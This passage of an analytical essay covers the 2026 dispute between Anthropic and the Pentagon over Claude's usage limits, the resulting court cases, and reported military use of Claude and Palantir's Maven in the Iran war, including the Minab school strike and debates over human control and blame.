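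Recordings would help too, because reporters do not always agree on what a speaker said. Poulson quotes Karp as calling the peace activists "actually the pro-war activists", while Angry Planet's *How Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon*, a podcast episode page, has "war activists". That difference is trivial, but Gioino's article on Karp's 2026 speech prints one sentence two ways. In one version Karp warns technology companies not to "screw" the military, and in the other not to "sue" it.

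## How her reporting bears on the dispute over AI targeting

Karp gave that speech during a dispute over whether an AI company, in this case Anthropic, can sell a model to the military and still forbid some uses of it. Anthropic was already involved in defence work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

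Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth's order came before the February news report that Pirate Wires (2026) describes as the start of the quarrel. According to that report, US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

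The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut the company out of defence work. Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* recounts that the Pentagon also brought up the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused on 26 February. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic forbids. The dispute was therefore mostly over who decides how Claude is used.

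Hegseth announced the label on social media the next day and suggested that defence contractors could do no business with Anthropic. Trump appeared to extend the ban to every federal agency, the law firm Venable noted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The formal letter of 4 March was narrower, and Amodei read it in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) as covering only the use of Claude in work under Pentagon contracts. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

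Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that this ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would.

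### Why the Palantir demonstrations mattered

The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026). Understanding what the Pentagon stood to lose therefore required looking at Palantir's software, which Haskins did in a WIRED report published in March.

Her report is useful because it described uses that neither prohibition covered. In NDTV's account, an analyst asks the chatbot about enemy activity and possible responses. This is not mass surveillance of Americans, nor is it an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides whether to attack. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about the outer limits of military AI, while Anthropic's terms already permitted much of the work of targeting.

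Her report describes what the software could do and is not evidence about any particular strike. Haskins does not appear to have taken a public position on autonomous weapons. She has been openly sceptical of surveillance companies, but inferring a view on weapons from that would be a guess. Former officers, lawyers, campaigners and company executives made the ethical arguments over AI targeting, and those arguments should not be attributed to her.

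### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, hours after Trump's order to stop using Claude. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it anyway. The Wall Street Journal listed the tasks as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", in words quoted by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

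Claude was only one part of the Maven Smart System, so a strike planned in Maven did not necessarily involve Claude. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that Maven, which Palantir built on top of Gotham, takes only some of its data from language models. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. In a video that Palantir posted in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how the software queues possible targets for military leaders to consider. People had previously moved them by hand between eight or nine systems, he said in remarks quoted by KTVZ.

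American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within about a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Stanley swore in a declaration that AI had helped US forces strike 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, as Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed. That is about one target every three minutes. Checking each target could have taken longer, since many people work at once and planners had presumably chosen some targets before the war. None of these figures shows how many of the targets were correct.

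Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement quoted by Newswav that AI helped to sift data and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. No public evidence contradicts him, but he did not say how long the officers who approved the strikes had to decide or what they could see. The Pentagon's records may not help much. When asked about civilian deaths in American strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was impossible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press.

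### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Michigan Public (2026) puts it at 165 or more. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security notes that those buildings were a lawful target.

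A preliminary American assessment in March found the United States at fault. Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Futurism. Accounts differ on what the officers believed they were hitting. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person said the building was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officials had confused the two.

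Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information placed a school on the site, so the outdated data could have been caught. Semafor's sources blamed people for failing to keep the records current, but said reviewers who saw only the outdated information had little reason to doubt it.

In September Bloomberg reported a longer list of causes, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials named flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The summary comes from a partisan newsletter, and its headline overstates its contents by naming only AI. Over-reliance on AI is a human failing as well as a technical one. It is also compatible with stale data, because software that draws on a wrong record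 will pass the error along faster.

Claude's role is even less clear. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that the strike did not necessarily use the Claude-powered part of Maven. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amodei said in June he did not know what role the model had played, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses it. The public evidence indicates that American forces relied on an outdated record and failed to check it. Officials reportedly think AI contributed, but the evidence does not show that an AI chose the school.

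The Pentagon's findings would help, but it had not released them by late November. Trump said in the summer that he had not read the report and added, "I don't think it was us", according to AP (2026). Amnesty International USA noted that the Senate Armed Services Committee has voted to limit Hegseth's travel money until he publishes the investigation.

### Speed, control and blame

The military argument for speed begins with the problem of unused information. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff left much of what they collected "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges policymakers to pay serious attention to autonomous weapons, accepts that a force gains an advantage if it can observe, decide and act before its enemy does.

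Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, answers that operators have very little time to review what the software gives them, so "mistakes will be made". He also told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

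Both men have a point, but they are partly talking about different kinds of targets. A slow decision can mean losing a missile launcher, which may drive away within minutes, but a building will still be there tomorrow, so an officer usually has time to ask for a new picture of it. Commanders could use the hours of analysis that software saves to make that extra check, but the Iran figures suggest that they wanted more strikes.

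Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, cares more about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than about whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies the existing process can make the same mistake faster. This objection is more practical than most because a military can act on it without giving up the software.

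David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. He wants commanders to keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, says that China, Russia and others are trying to build weapons that fire without a person, and that the United States is not.

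Critics reply that a person can approve a strike without really controlling it. Witnesses made this argument to Congress on 16 September, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) gives reasons to take it seriously. People under pressure may rely too much on a machine's answer, fix on the first suggestion they see, or gradually lose the skill to judge it. Standard tests of AI models barely cover these problems. Deptula's distinction is sound, but in practice an officer who can see only the recommendation does not really control the strike. Palantir's own demonstration had the same weakness. The Pentagon could provide better evidence by publishing how often officers reject Maven's proposals and how long they take to decide.

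The lawyers and officials who discuss blame mostly start with the people who made the decision. Officials told the New York Times that Minab would count as human error whatever part AI had played. According to the Asser Institute's analysis, which goes much further, the failure to take precautions was so apparent that the targeting staff could hardly deny having knowingly accepted the risk. That seems too harsh on the reviewers if, as Semafor reported, they never saw a newer picture, but it may fit whoever was responsible for updating the record.

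Amodei also relies on the principle that a person makes the final decision. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. Marwa Fatafta of the campaign group Access Now rejects that sort of defence and calls technology companies "the new arms dealers". Her group and about 200 others want binding duties imposed on these companies, according to Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*. Feldstein gives another reason to look at the companies. When software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can cause outsized harm. But militaries should share the blame when the software lacks features that protect civilians, because, according to Lewis, they rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them".

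### Whether a company may set limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about trust. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a version of this argument in September, writing that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. An army cannot easily rely on a supplier that might do that during a war.

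Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that distrusts a model can decline to buy it. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Judge Lin, ruling on the parallel designation, pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check" to punish critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

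Dunbar's reply is convincing about the Pentagon's own purchases, especially since Palantir's platform can run other models, but it is weaker for contractors. If the fear is that Anthropic might change how Claude behaves, a contractor using Claude on a defence project would bring in the same risk. But Katsas described a fear rather than something Anthropic had done, and the company had stated its two limits openly in its contract.

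"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reports that the Federation of American Scientists considers the similar phrase "all lawful purposes" nebulous. No binding treaty specifically governs AI in targeting. The Pentagon's wording would leave most hard cases to its own lawyers, while Anthropic's would let a private company settle two of them. Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions would have required anyone to look at a newer picture of the school in Minab.

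Congress could write that kind of rule itself. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions that lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections for civilians.
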